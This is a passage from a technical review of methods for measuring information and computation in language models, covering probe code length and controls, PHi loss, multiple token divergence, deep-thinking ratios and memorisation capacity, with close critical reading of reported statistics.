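Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging on a second dataset, the first layer's accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. They report that the random network gave longer codes in all seven tasks, but one result in their table contradicts this. For the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer's variational code was 56.8 kilobits with the trained network and 54.3 with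 the random one.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that code length depends on how much data the researcher encodes. Suppose a probe on one representation takes 0.5 bits per label from the start and never improves. A probe on another takes 2 bits per label for the first 1,000 labels and 0.1 bits per label after that. The first representation gives the shorter code up to 4,750 labels, and the second does beyond that. Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss and comparing how much data a probe needs to reach it. In this example, a probe needs less data to reach 0.5 bits on the first representation, but it can reach 0.1 bits only on the second.

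### Whether the probe learns the task

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a representation that contains a property and a probe that learns to predict it. The entropy of the labels minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the labels and the representation. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

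BERT almost certainly gives every sentence different hidden states, so a sentence's hidden states together contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and recommend that future work define what it means for information to be easy to extract.

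Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in 11 languages. In English, the part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's hidden states cannot contain less information than the word alone, because in principle they identify the word. But with a limited number of examples, the probe could not learn to extract that information as well from BERT as from fastText.

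Pimentel and colleagues also criticise random labels as a control. The best way to do such a task is to memorise each word's label, so selectivity penalises probes that are good at memorising, even though learning a language involves memorising words. Using the control also requires assuming that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Voita and Titov's results do not fit that assumption, since the code length for random labels rose from 302 to 717 kilobits between layers even though the probe design stayed the same. Any labels attached to words are easier to learn from hidden states that clearly identify the word.

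The assumption led to a contradiction in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prompts to make a language model do the probing. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only about 20 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested it was the least likely to learn the task itself. Another possible control is to randomise the hidden states instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls are equivalent.

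The definition of usable information includes the choice of probe. The amount a linear classifier can extract is well defined, but it may differ from the amount a deep network can extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what the hidden state contributes beyond a baseline, such as the word vector. One probe receives the baseline and the hidden state, and another receives the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state, so both can use anything that can be learned from the baseline alone.

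Conditional probing includes synergy between the baseline and the hidden state, which is information about the label that only the two together provide. Separate tests of each miss it. For example, if the label is the exclusive-or of a random bit in the baseline and a random bit in the hidden state, subtracting one separate score from the other gives 0, while conditional probing with a nonlinear probe gives 1 bit.

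### Probes in recent work on language models

Researchers still use these methods on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes probes scored by code length in its study of how models use context. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares representations in terms of usable information.

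*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single examples, which is the code length of the correct answer without the input minus its code length with the input. Unlike the average, this value can be negative. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 without the input and 1/4 with it, the value is 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

Newer controls target more specific shortcuts than memorised words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning text recover the correct answer when inserted elsewhere, then uses probes to predict which ones will succeed. Hidden states from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the outcomes among hidden states at the same position.

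The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing would score 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones, so position alone cannot explain these results. The average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies errors in which the hidden state contains the correct answer but the model gives a different one. It defines routing efficiency as the mutual information between the correct answer and the model's output, divided by the mutual information between the correct answer and the hidden state. If the hidden state carries 2 bits about which of four values is correct and the output carries 0.5 bits, the efficiency is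 25%.

The paper estimates a lower bound for each quantity, using the model's error rate for the output and a probe for the hidden state. The ratio of two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true efficiency, so it is only a rough estimate. A sufficiently powerful probe could also compute the answer itself from a hidden state that only preserves the question. The model would then appear to have computed the answer without using it in its output.

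## The unpredictability of hidden states

The prediction of hidden states (PHi) loss, which Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how much information each new hidden state contains that was not predicted from earlier ones. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require a researcher to choose a target. Hidden states should be predictable when a network recites a software licence, and harder to predict when it has to work out an unfamiliar automaton.

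### History compression

The idea comes from work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Adaptive History Compression for Learning to Divide and Conquer*, pointed out that anyone who has a predictor for a sequence can rebuild the whole sequence from the inputs the predictor failed to predict and the times at which they occurred. He called this the principle of history compression.

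He used it to build a system of two networks, the automatizer and the chunker. The automatizer is trained to predict every input, and the chunker receives only the inputs that the automatizer fails to predict. The automatizer also learns to predict the chunker's hidden state, which helps it remember events that matter much later. One test used two sequences that differed only in their first symbol, which the network had to remember for 20 steps. An ordinary recurrent network had not learned the task after a million training sequences, while the two-network system needed fewer than 5,000 in 13 of 17 runs.

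In that system, an input either counts as predicted or does not. Schmidhuber's *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions* also describes a continuous version, in which inputs with longer code lengths change the stored history more. In *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992) trained networks to sort patterns into classes that were predictable but as specific as possible. Without the specificity requirement, a network could put every pattern in the same class, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The PHi layer involves a similar trade-off.

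### The PHi layer

The PHi layer sits between the lower and upper layers of a network. At position t, the lower layers produce a hidden state hₜ, which would normally pass directly to the upper layers. The PHi layer instead passes them a reconstruction of hₜ, made from the latent zₜ, a noisy version of hₜ.

An encoder first converts hₜ into a bell curve for each number in the latent, with a centre and a width. The layer draws zₜ at random from these curves, and a decoder converts it into the reconstruction. The layer also contains a predictor, called the prior, which uses only the earlier latents z₁ to zₜ₋₁ to predict the bell curves for zₜ. The encoder and decoder are simple linear functions, and the prior is a single transformer layer. The PHi loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of curves:

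PHi loss at t = KL( encoder's distribution for zₜ given hₜ ‖ prior's distribution for zₜ given z₁, …, zₜ₋₁ ).

This is the same calculation that Hinton and van Camp used for noisy weights, applied to hidden states. Suppose the latent is a single number and the encoder's curve is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the prior predicts a curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the PHi loss is 3.3 bits. If the prior predicts the right centre with a standard deviation of 0.2, the loss is 0.5 bits. But if it predicts a centre of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss is 72 bits. A confident but wrong prior can therefore make the loss much larger than the amount of new information in the latent.

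The upper layers have access to every earlier reconstruction, so the network only has to pass on each piece of information once. A sequence's score is its average PHi loss per token.

### Removing useless information

Training minimises the sum of two losses at each position:

total loss = next-token loss + PHi loss.

Suppose a story has four characters, and storing which one is speaking adds 2 bits to the PHi loss. If this information reduces the next-token loss by 5 bits over the following sentences, storing it lowers the total loss by 3 bits. If it reduces the next-token loss by only 1 bit, storing it raises the total loss by 1 bit. The encoder can leave it out by making its bell curves match the prior's prediction.

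Random tokens that never recur do not help predict later ones, so the best latent contains no information about them. The PHi loss can then be close to zero while the next-token loss is at its maximum. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the "noisy TV" problem with prediction error, in which an agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly gets stuck watching static. They class the PHi loss with information gain, or Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes a model's beliefs.

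In practice, the two losses had different weights per bit. For networks trained from scratch, Herrmann and colleagues averaged the PHi loss over the latent's 768 numbers instead of summing it, so storing 2 bits added only 0.003 bits to the total loss. With this weighting, almost any useful detail is worth storing, and the PHi loss mainly removes useless information.

The layer can also discard too much. In posterior collapse, the encoder's distributions match the prior's at every position. The PHi loss is then zero, but the latents give the upper layers no information about the input. To prevent this in the networks trained from scratch, Herrmann and colleagues added a method from *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (2022), which uses a critic to detect when latents and inputs have become independent and then adds a penalty.

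### Four tasks

Herrmann and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 2 layers. Both had hidden states of 768 numbers and a PHi layer in the middle. Each input came from one of four tasks, chosen at random:

- Memorised sequences, assembled from 10 fixed random sequences that recurred throughout training.
- Memorised automata, with new samples from one of 10 fixed automata.
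- Fresh automata, with samples from a new automaton for every input.
- Random tokens.

To make training more robust, they altered 20% of the tokens in half of the training examples, but left the test examples unchanged.

Only the fresh automata produced a high PHi loss, and this held for both architectures over 10 training runs. Random tokens had a low PHi loss despite their high next-token loss. So the measure gave the expected result for three of the six test cases, including the contrast between random tokens and fresh automata, which next-token loss gets wrong. The experiments did not include a cryptographic generator, whose output should behave like random tokens.

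### More complex automata

A good measure should also increase with the amount of structure a network has to find. Herrmann and colleagues quantified this structure with the automaton's code length, the number of bits needed to specify its tokens and arrows. For example, an automaton might have 4 states, 8 arrows and 4 tokens chosen from 16. There are 1,820 ways to choose the tokens, so specifying them takes 10.8 bits. Each arrow takes 2 bits for its origin, 2 for its target and 2 for its token, or 48 bits for all eight. The total is about 59 bits.

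The 59 bits are an upper limit on the description length. The code numbers the states and lists the arrows in a particular order, but neither the numbering nor the order affects the sequences the automaton produces, so about 20 of the bits are unnecessary. The code lengths of the automata in the experiments ranged from roughly 30 bits to more than 500.

Herrmann and colleagues trained a transformer only on fresh automata, then gave it samples from 1,000 new ones. More complex automata tend to be less predictable, so a higher PHi loss might only reflect a higher next-token loss. The researchers therefore compared tokens with similar next-token losses. At every level of next-token loss, the PHi loss was higher for more complex automata.

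They also calculated a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. Controlling for next-token loss, the partial correlation between the average PHi loss and the automaton's code length was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.43. Squaring this correlation shows that PHi loss accounts for about 14% of the variation in complexity that next-token loss leaves unexplained.

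If the quantities were normally distributed, this figure would mean that, of two automata with the same next-token loss, the one with the higher PHi loss is the more complex about 62% of the time. The relation is clear on average but too weak for PHi loss to measure the complexity of a single automaton.

### Copied blocks

When a block of random tokens appears twice, the PHi loss rises. Predicting the second copy requires the first, so the first copy has to pass through the latent. Herrmann and colleagues confirmed this with a fifth task in which every random block occurred twice in the same input. The transformer's PHi loss was relatively high on this task, although significantly lower than on fresh automata. Many tokens had a low next-token loss but a high PHi loss. The LSTM showed no such group of tokens, probably because it had trouble copying.

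The amount of copying also matters. A block of 100 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 16 contains 400 bits. If the block appears twice, the average over the whole input is 2 bits per token. If it appears four times, the input is twice as long and the average falls to 1 bit. The average also falls to 1 bit if 200 random tokens that never recur follow the two copies. Herrmann and colleagues note that their one-to-one ratio of new blocks to copies maximises the PHi loss.

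How the PHi loss relates to formal concepts such as sophistication is still an open question. Repetition could raise the PHi loss of ordinary text. For example, a contract with many names and reference numbers that recur later may have a high PHi loss even if it requires little reasoning.

### Adding the layer to a pretrained model

Training a large model from scratch with a PHi layer would take a lot of compute. Herrmann and colleagues instead added one to the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, kept the model's own weights fixed and trained only the new layer. They made 14 versions, placing the PHi layer after the model's 2nd layer in the first version, after the 4th in the second, and so on up to the 28th. They trained each one for 10,000 steps on web text and mathematics problems.

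They tested these versions on five kinds of text. They expected three of them to require little new computation: simple routines such as a multiplication table or one string repeated 64 times, three software licences, and text with shuffled words. The other two were the openings of ten stories and a private collection of Python code. They assumed that the model had not seen the stories, which Project Gutenberg had recently published. However, several are by authors from the early twentieth century or earlier, so other copies may have been in the training data.

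The results depended heavily on where the added layer was placed. In early positions, the next-token loss rose sharply while the PHi loss was very low, which the researchers attribute mainly to posterior collapse. A low PHi loss there means only that the layer has blocked the information. In later positions, the layer hardly affected the model's predictions. When it was placed after layers 18 to 24, the stories and code had a higher PHi loss than the other three kinds of text.

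Herrmann and colleagues chose this range partly because PHi loss differed most between the tasks there, so this comparison cannot independently confirm that the measure works. The agreement between neighbouring positions makes chance a less likely explanation, but all the versions used the same model and the same small set of texts. The choice is less of a problem for the later experiments, which used other data. In one of them, with the layer placed after layer 20, more complex automata again had a higher PHi loss at most levels of next-token loss.

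The researchers admit they have only rules of thumb for placing the layer. Someone using the method on another model would need to find the right position again, ideally choosing it on one set of texts and testing it on another.

### Mathematics problems

The MATH dataset contains competition problems with worked solutions and difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Herrmann and colleagues measured the average PHi loss while Llama processed each worked solution. Harder problems had a higher PHi loss, but the partial correlation with difficulty was only 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.09.

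The narrow interval shows that the relation is unlikely to be an accident, but it is very weak. PHi loss explains only about 0.6% of the variation in difficulty that remains after accounting for next-token loss. Under the same assumption of a normal distribution, choosing the solution with the higher PHi loss would identify the harder of two problems about 52.5% of the time. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, the measure therefore gives almost no indication of whether a particular problem is hard, although Herrmann and colleagues say in a summary for general readers that they detect when a model is "thinking hard".

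Another experiment tested whether the PHi loss is related to correct reasoning. Llama wrote several step-by-step solutions to each problem in GSM-8k, a collection of school mathematics problems. The researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. Choosing the solution with the higher PHi loss gave the correct one significantly more often than guessing. Choosing the solution with the lower next-token loss gave the correct one 71% of the time.

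Solutions with a high PHi loss were more likely to be correct. This is surprising because solutions with a low next-token loss were also more likely to be correct, and the two losses are positively correlated. The relation between PHi loss and correctness was strong when the researchers controlled for next-token loss. They suggest that a good solution is both coherent, which lowers the next-token loss, and interesting, which raises the PHi loss.

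They also looked separately at "counterintuitive" pairs, in which the incorrect solution had the lower next-token loss. A higher PHi loss again indicated the correct solution, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The correct solution in these pairs has the higher next-token loss by definition, and the two losses tend to rise together, so it would often have the higher PHi loss even if PHi loss had no connection with correctness.

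The same comparison on MATH gave similar results, although choosing the answer with the lower next-token loss was correct only about 52% of the time. Among counterintuitive pairs, the PHi loss was strongly related to correctness on difficult problems but unrelated on easy ones. Herrmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that wrong answers to difficult problems are often too simple, while wrong answers to easy ones come from factual errors or misconceptions.

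Length may also contribute to this result. The PHi loss is an average over tokens, so repeating earlier steps lowers it by adding tokens with little new information. If incorrect solutions contain more repetition, that alone would lower their average. The researchers mention that the average suits sequences of a fixed length and suggest trying other ways of combining the values, such as a sum. The finding also may not apply to other models, since the same group later found the opposite relation between correctness and a related measure, multiple token divergence (MTD).

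### New information or computation

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish two reasons a hidden state can be hard to predict in their follow-up paper. The latest token may contain new information, or the lower layers may have done processing that the prior cannot reproduce. A character's surname in a novel is new information, and the model may need it later, but storing it takes little computation. The text "37 × 43 =", by contrast, already determines the answer, 1,591. If the lower layers calculate it, the result can raise the PHi loss only if the prior fails to do the same calculation.

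The definition of KL divergence makes it possible to separate these contributions. Averaged over many texts, the total PHi loss of a text is

I(text; latents) + KL(actual distribution of the latents ‖ prior's distribution),

where I is mutual information. The first term is the information that the latents contain about the text, so it cannot exceed the text's entropy. The second is the extra code length that results from the prior's errors, and it has no such limit.

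Herrmann and colleagues report that the hidden states take many more bits to encode than the tokens do. The text's entropy cannot account for these extra bits, so a large part of the PHi loss must come from the second term. Some of it may reflect computation too difficult for a single transformer layer to reproduce. But small errors also accumulate. An error of 0.05 bits in each of the latent's 768 numbers adds up to about 38 bits per token, while a token from a vocabulary of 16 contains at most 4 bits. The researchers think the large number of dimensions is the most likely reason for the long codes.

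One can also compare the transformer's scores with the amount of useful information in each task. The estimates below assume a vocabulary of 16 tokens, automata with 8 states and two arrows from each state, and inputs of 15 samples with 30 tokens each. Following an automaton takes up to 1 bit per token, because each token reveals which of two arrows the automaton took.

| Task | Useful information per token, at most | PHi loss |
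|---|---|---|
| Memorised sequences | about 0.1 bits | low |
| Memorised automata | about 1 bit | low |
| Fresh automata | about 1.4 bits | high |
| Random tokens | 0 bits | low |
| Random blocks, each appearing twice | about 2 bits | intermediate |

If the PHi loss reflected only useful information, the copied blocks would score highest, and memorised automata would score nearly as high as fresh ones. The measured order fits better with the idea that the loss also reflects computation. The timing of the scores supports this idea too, since high values on fresh automata appeared especially late in the sequences, whereas an ideal learner would gain most of its information about the automaton early on. This evidence is less clear, however, because a real network may need to see many samples before it can use them.

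Herrmann and colleagues tried to isolate the computation by giving the prior direct access to the latest token. The prior could then read a surname directly, so the surname would add little to the PHi loss, but the result of a multiplication would still add to it. They trained each version of the network eight times. The change did not make the PHi loss better at separating fresh automata from the other tasks. Among individual tokens with similar next-token losses, the PHi loss clearly increased with the automaton's complexity only in the original version. Some of the original measure's success may therefore come from new information in the input, or the modified version may be harder to train.

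Neither version includes computation in the layers above the PHi layer. In the copying task, for example, the upper layers can search the earlier latents for the matching block, which does not directly affect the PHi loss. If the PHi layer is placed after layer 20 of Llama, the last eight layers could do a lot of computation without changing the score.

Herrmann and colleagues hope to use the PHi loss as a reward for agents that explore without instructions. Such an agent would have to decide what to study before putting effort into it, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that measures of information gain become available only after a model has processed the material. According to the follow-up paper, the noisy layer can also make the model's predictions worse, its training can be unstable, and the results are sensitive to its position and to the weights of the losses. MTD avoids adding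 noise to the model by comparing predictions of the next token instead of hidden states.

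## Divergence from a shallow predictor

Some recent language models contain a small extra module that predicts upcoming tokens with less computation than the full model needs. Developers use it to speed up text generation, because the full model can check several of the module's guesses at once. In *Multiple Token Divergence*, Herrmann and colleagues use these modules to measure computation. If a module with a single transformer block makes nearly the same prediction as the full model, the full model did little difficult computation at that position.

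Multiple token divergence (MTD) is the KL divergence between two predictions of the same token:

MTD at t = KL( full model's prediction of token t + 1 ‖ shallow module's prediction of token t + 1 ).

The full model passes every token up to t through all its layers. The shallow module starts from the full model's final hidden states up to position t − 1. It can therefore use the results of the full model's computation on earlier tokens, but not on token t.

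Suppose a text reads "37 × 43 =". If the full model gives 1,591 a probability of 1, while the shallow module spreads its probability evenly over 64 numbers that include 1,591, the MTD is 6 bits. If the text reads "My lucky number is" and both spread their probability evenly over the same 64 numbers, the next-token loss is 6 bits but the MTD is zero. The MTD should also be close to zero for a repeated token, which both can predict, and for random tokens or the output of a cryptographic generator, which neither can predict. Logical depth also separates quick predictions from slow ones, but it measures a program's running time, whereas the MTD compares two networks of fixed depth.

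MTD can miss computation that the model does ahead of time. If the full model computes 1,591 as soon as it reads "43", both predictors may agree that "=" comes next, so the MTD is low. One token later, the shallow module can read the answer from the earlier hidden state, so the MTD is low again.

### New input and hard computation

The two predictions can also differ because the full model receives a token that the shallow module does not. Suppose a model has memorised an automaton and represents the automaton's current state, which has two outgoing arrows. Each arrow leads to a different state with two possible next tokens, and all four of these tokens are different. Without the latest token, the shallow module's best prediction gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. The full model can use the latest token to identify which arrow the automaton took, so it gives the two tokens that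 can follow a probability of 1/2 each. The MTD is 1 bit, although looking up the new state takes very little computation.

Herrmann and colleagues give a more extreme example. A model has learned two kinds of sequence, random tokens and one particular token repeated. Identifying the kind takes 1 bit of information, so the PHi loss would be low. But the prediction can change from uniform to certain, giving a divergence of log₂ of the vocabulary size, or 16 bits for 65,536 tokens.

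This figure is an upper limit, reached only if the shallow module still predicts a uniform distribution when the full model already assigns all its probability to the repeated token. A shallow module that assigned equal probability to both kinds of sequence would give the repeated token a probability of about 1/2, and the MTD would be only about 1 bit.

Giving the shallow module the latest token removes this difference in input, as it does for the prior in the PHi layer, so only the difference in processing remains. Modules in existing language models commonly have access to the latest token already.

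Herrmann and colleagues compared MTD, with and without the latest token, to both versions of PHi loss in small transformers trained on memorised sequences, memorised automata, fresh automata, random tokens and copied blocks. MTD with the latest token separated the tasks most clearly. It was high for fresh automata and low for the other four tasks. Without the latest token, MTD was also high for memorised automata, as expected from the example with the two arrows.

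The low value for copied blocks is an improvement on PHi loss, which gave them an intermediate score. One transformer block can in principle do the copying by searching the earlier hidden states for the latest token and retrieving the token that followed it.

MTD with the latest token also had the strongest relation to the automaton's code length. The partial correlation, controlling for next-token loss, was 0.524 (95% confidence interval 0.480 to 0.565). MTD accounts for about 27% of the variation in complexity that next-token loss leaves unexplained, compared with 14% for PHi loss in the earlier paper. By the calculation used for PHi loss, of two automata, the one with the higher MTD would be more complex about 68% of the time, rather than 62%. Without the latest token, the partial correlation was negative.

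### Difficulty of mathematics problems

Herrmann and colleagues tested MiMo-7B, a pretrained model from Xiaomi with 7 billion weights. Xiaomi had trained it with a shallow module from the start, so the researchers did not have to add or train anything. They measured MTD and next-token loss on the worked solutions in the MATH dataset.

Average MTD rose with problem difficulty (correlation 0.179), while average next-token loss fell (−0.249). Tokens in solutions to harder problems were therefore easier for the model to predict on average, but its predictions differed more from the shallow module's. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the model uses more of its capacity on hard problems. Total loss over a solution did rise with difficulty, because harder problems have longer solutions.

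Both relations are weak. MTD accounts for about 3% of the variation in difficulty and next-token loss for about 6%, so the loss predicted difficulty better in this test, provided one knew that a lower loss meant a harder problem. MTD adds some information beyond the loss, since its partial correlation with difficulty was 0.162 after controlling for the loss. The corresponding figure for PHi loss on Llama 3.2 was 0.079.

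The results were similar when MiMo wrote its own solutions, ten for each problem. The partial correlation between MTD and difficulty was 0.199, and harder problems had a higher MTD throughout the solution.

### Correct and incorrect solutions

Herrmann and colleagues then paired a correct solution by MiMo with an incorrect one to the same problem. On MATH, choosing the solution with the lower average MTD identified the correct one 67.1% of the time, and choosing by lower next-token loss did so 73.3% of the time. When the same solution had both the lower MTD and the lower loss, it was correct in 80.4% of cases. On the school problems in GSM-8k, the three figures were 66.0%, 72.2% and 75.5%.

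One figure caption in the paper reverses this relation and associates correct solutions with higher MTD. The paper's text and tables contradict the caption, as does the abstract of the version Herrmann and colleagues published at ICLR 2026.

The 80.4% figure applies only to pairs on which the two criteria agreed. If all three percentages for MATH come from the same pairs, the criteria agreed on about 66% of them, and the solution with the lower loss was correct on about 59% of the rest. Using the loss to settle disagreements would mean always choosing the solution with the lower loss, which is correct 73.3% of the time. MTD helps identify which of these choices are more reliable.

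Herrmann and colleagues take the higher accuracy as evidence that MTD contains information about correctness that the loss does not. However, MTD and next-token loss tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.255 for MiMo's own solutions). Pairs on which the two measures agree may therefore have a large difference in loss, and the loss alone would already be more reliable on such pairs.

The paper also presents Divergence Steering, a decoding method that shifts the model's choice of tokens towards or away from the shallow module's prediction. The method improved some results on creative tasks but did not clearly improve reasoning in preliminary tests.

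### Size of the shallow module

MTD depends on how capable the shallow module is. A module as powerful as the full model, with the same input, could match its every prediction, making the MTD zero for any text. A module that always predicted a uniform distribution would give an MTD of log₂ of the vocabulary size, minus the entropy of the full model's prediction. A repeated token would then have the highest possible score because the full model predicts it with certainty.

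To test how much module size matters, Herrmann and colleagues trained modules with one, two and three transformer blocks for Mistral 7B, which has no such module of its own. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained each module to match the model's predictions, which took 9 to 11 hours on a consumer graphics card. The table compares the results on MATH, including correlations between MTD and difficulty that control for next-token loss.

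| | MiMo | Mistral, 1 block | Mistral, 2 blocks | Mistral, 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, provided solutions | 0.162 | 0.109 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Correlation, model's own solutions | 0.199 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Lower MTD is correct | 67.1% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Lower loss is correct | 73.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Correct when both agree | 80.4% | 63.0% | 62.7% | 62.7% |

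Using three blocks instead of one lowered the average MTD by 22%, but hardly changed its relation to difficulty or correctness. The choice of model mattered much more. On Mistral's own solutions, MTD accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in difficulty that the loss left unexplained. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that training a model together with its shallow module from the start may have benefits.

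A high MTD also does not mean that the extra layers improved the prediction. If the full model's probabilities were exactly right, the average MTD would equal the difference between the module's loss and the full model's loss. For MiMo, the MTD was 0.469, but the difference in loss was only 0.080 (1.425 for the module and 1.345 for the full model). Most of the divergence therefore did not correspond to better prediction of the text. For Mistral with one block, the MTD was 0.553 and the difference in loss was 0.355.

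Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a high MTD may reflect simple patterns that are too much for the shallow module, rather than real computational effort. Memorised facts are a likely example. A full model can store the birthplaces of thousands of minor politicians in its weights, while one block has room for far fewer, so recalling a birthplace could produce a high MTD without any reasoning. In the small transformers, memorised sequences had a low MTD, but there were only ten such sequences. The tests on pretrained models did not include software licences or other memorised text.

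### The conflict with PHi loss

The MTD results on correctness are the opposite of those for PHi loss. In earlier experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, correct solutions by Llama 3.2 tended to have a higher PHi loss than incorrect ones, on both GSM-8k and MATH. The researchers attribute the difference to some models tending to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it. Extra computation would then be associated with correct answers in models that oversimplify and with incorrect answers in models that overcomplicate.

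But the experiments differed in more than the model:

| | PHi loss | MTD |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | MiMo and Mistral, 7 billion weights each |
| What the predictor has to match | hidden states | next-token predictions |
| Layers included | those below the added layer | all |
| Latest token available to the predictor | no | yes |
| Control for next-token loss | partial correlation | pairs on which MTD and loss agree |
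| Correct solutions tend to have | higher values | lower values |

A high PHi loss can come from new information in the text, which a good solution may need to keep for later steps. MTD with the latest token largely excludes that information. Correct solutions could therefore have a higher PHi loss and a lower MTD in the same model.

Next-token loss may also explain part of the MTD result. Correct solutions tend to have a lower next-token loss, which alone would lower both their MTD and their PHi loss. Their PHi loss was higher, however, so next-token loss cannot explain the PHi result in the same way.

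Neither paper reports both measures for the same pretrained model, so the published results cannot show whether the model or the measure caused the reversal. A direct test would be to train a shallow module for Llama 3.2 and score the same pairs of solutions with both measures. The training should not take long, since the modules for Mistral trained quickly.

### The layer at which predictions settle

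A related method needs no extra module because it reads a prediction from every layer of the model itself. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers and compares each resulting prediction with the final one. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is always finite. A prediction settles at the first layer where this divergence is 0.5 or less. A token whose prediction settles only in about the last 15% of the layers counts as a "deep-thinking token", and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a text.

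In one response by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 36 layers, predictions of words such as "and" often settled in early layers, while predictions of tokens after "=" settled in late ones. The prediction of the answer, "13", settled in earlier layers when the model repeated it. This fits the idea that a model does not have to recompute a result that is already in its context.

Chen and colleagues tested eight versions of reasoning models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. The deep-thinking ratio had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy, and the correlation was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations of model and test. Longer answers tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594.

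These correlations are not comparable with the 0.179 for MTD and difficulty, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by their ratio and correlated the ratio with each group's average accuracy. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers. If the five groups had equally spaced ratios and accuracies of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, the correlation would be 1, even though the ratio would barely help predict whether a single answer was correct.

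The direction of the relation can also depend on how one measures the distance between predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning level, the Jensen–Shannon version had a correlation of 0.869 with accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, while the KL divergence version had a correlation of −0.698. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the correlations were 0.895 and 0.409, respectively. Chen and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to KL divergence being asymmetric and numerically unstable, especially when early layers give flat predictions. MTD also uses KL divergence, but with a module trained to predict tokens, so it may not have the same problem. Still, changing only the formula reversed the sign on AIME, which makes it more plausible that the choice of measure contributed to the conflict between MTD and PHi loss.

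Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to select answers. They generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. For the two models tested, this matched or exceeded the accuracy of a vote among all 48, with about half as many generated tokens. Since a solution may run to thousands of tokens, the ratio over the first 50 can hardly measure the effort of the whole solution.

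Averages over tokens are also hard to compare when outputs differ in length. When GPT-OSS-120B ran at a higher reasoning level, its answers were more accurate but had a lower deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over a longer text, so each token needs less revision in the late layers. They caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or reasoning levels. Average MTD has the same limitation. A 200-token solution with an average MTD of 1 bit totals 200 bits, while a 1,000-token solution with an average of 0.5 bits totals 500 bits.

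## Memorisation and simplification during training

MTD and PHi loss describe what a network does with one input after training has fixed its weights. During training, the weights can store both details of particular examples and rules that also apply to new examples. Both lower the training loss, so the loss alone does not show which kind of information a network is storing.

### Storage capacity

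Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two kinds by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the data. They define the unintended memorisation of a text as

code length under the reference model − code length under whichever of the two models predicts the text better.

Suppose a training text contains a phone number of ten random digits. The reference model needs about 33 bits to encode it. If the trained model needs only 3, it has memorised 30 bits. A training text might also give the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. A reference model that can do arithmetic would predict those digits too, so predicting them would count as generalisation.

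Random tokens have no patterns to generalise from, so everything a model learns about them is memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen uniformly at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token contains 11 bits and each sequence contains 704 bits. As they increased the number of training sequences, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights could memorise 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

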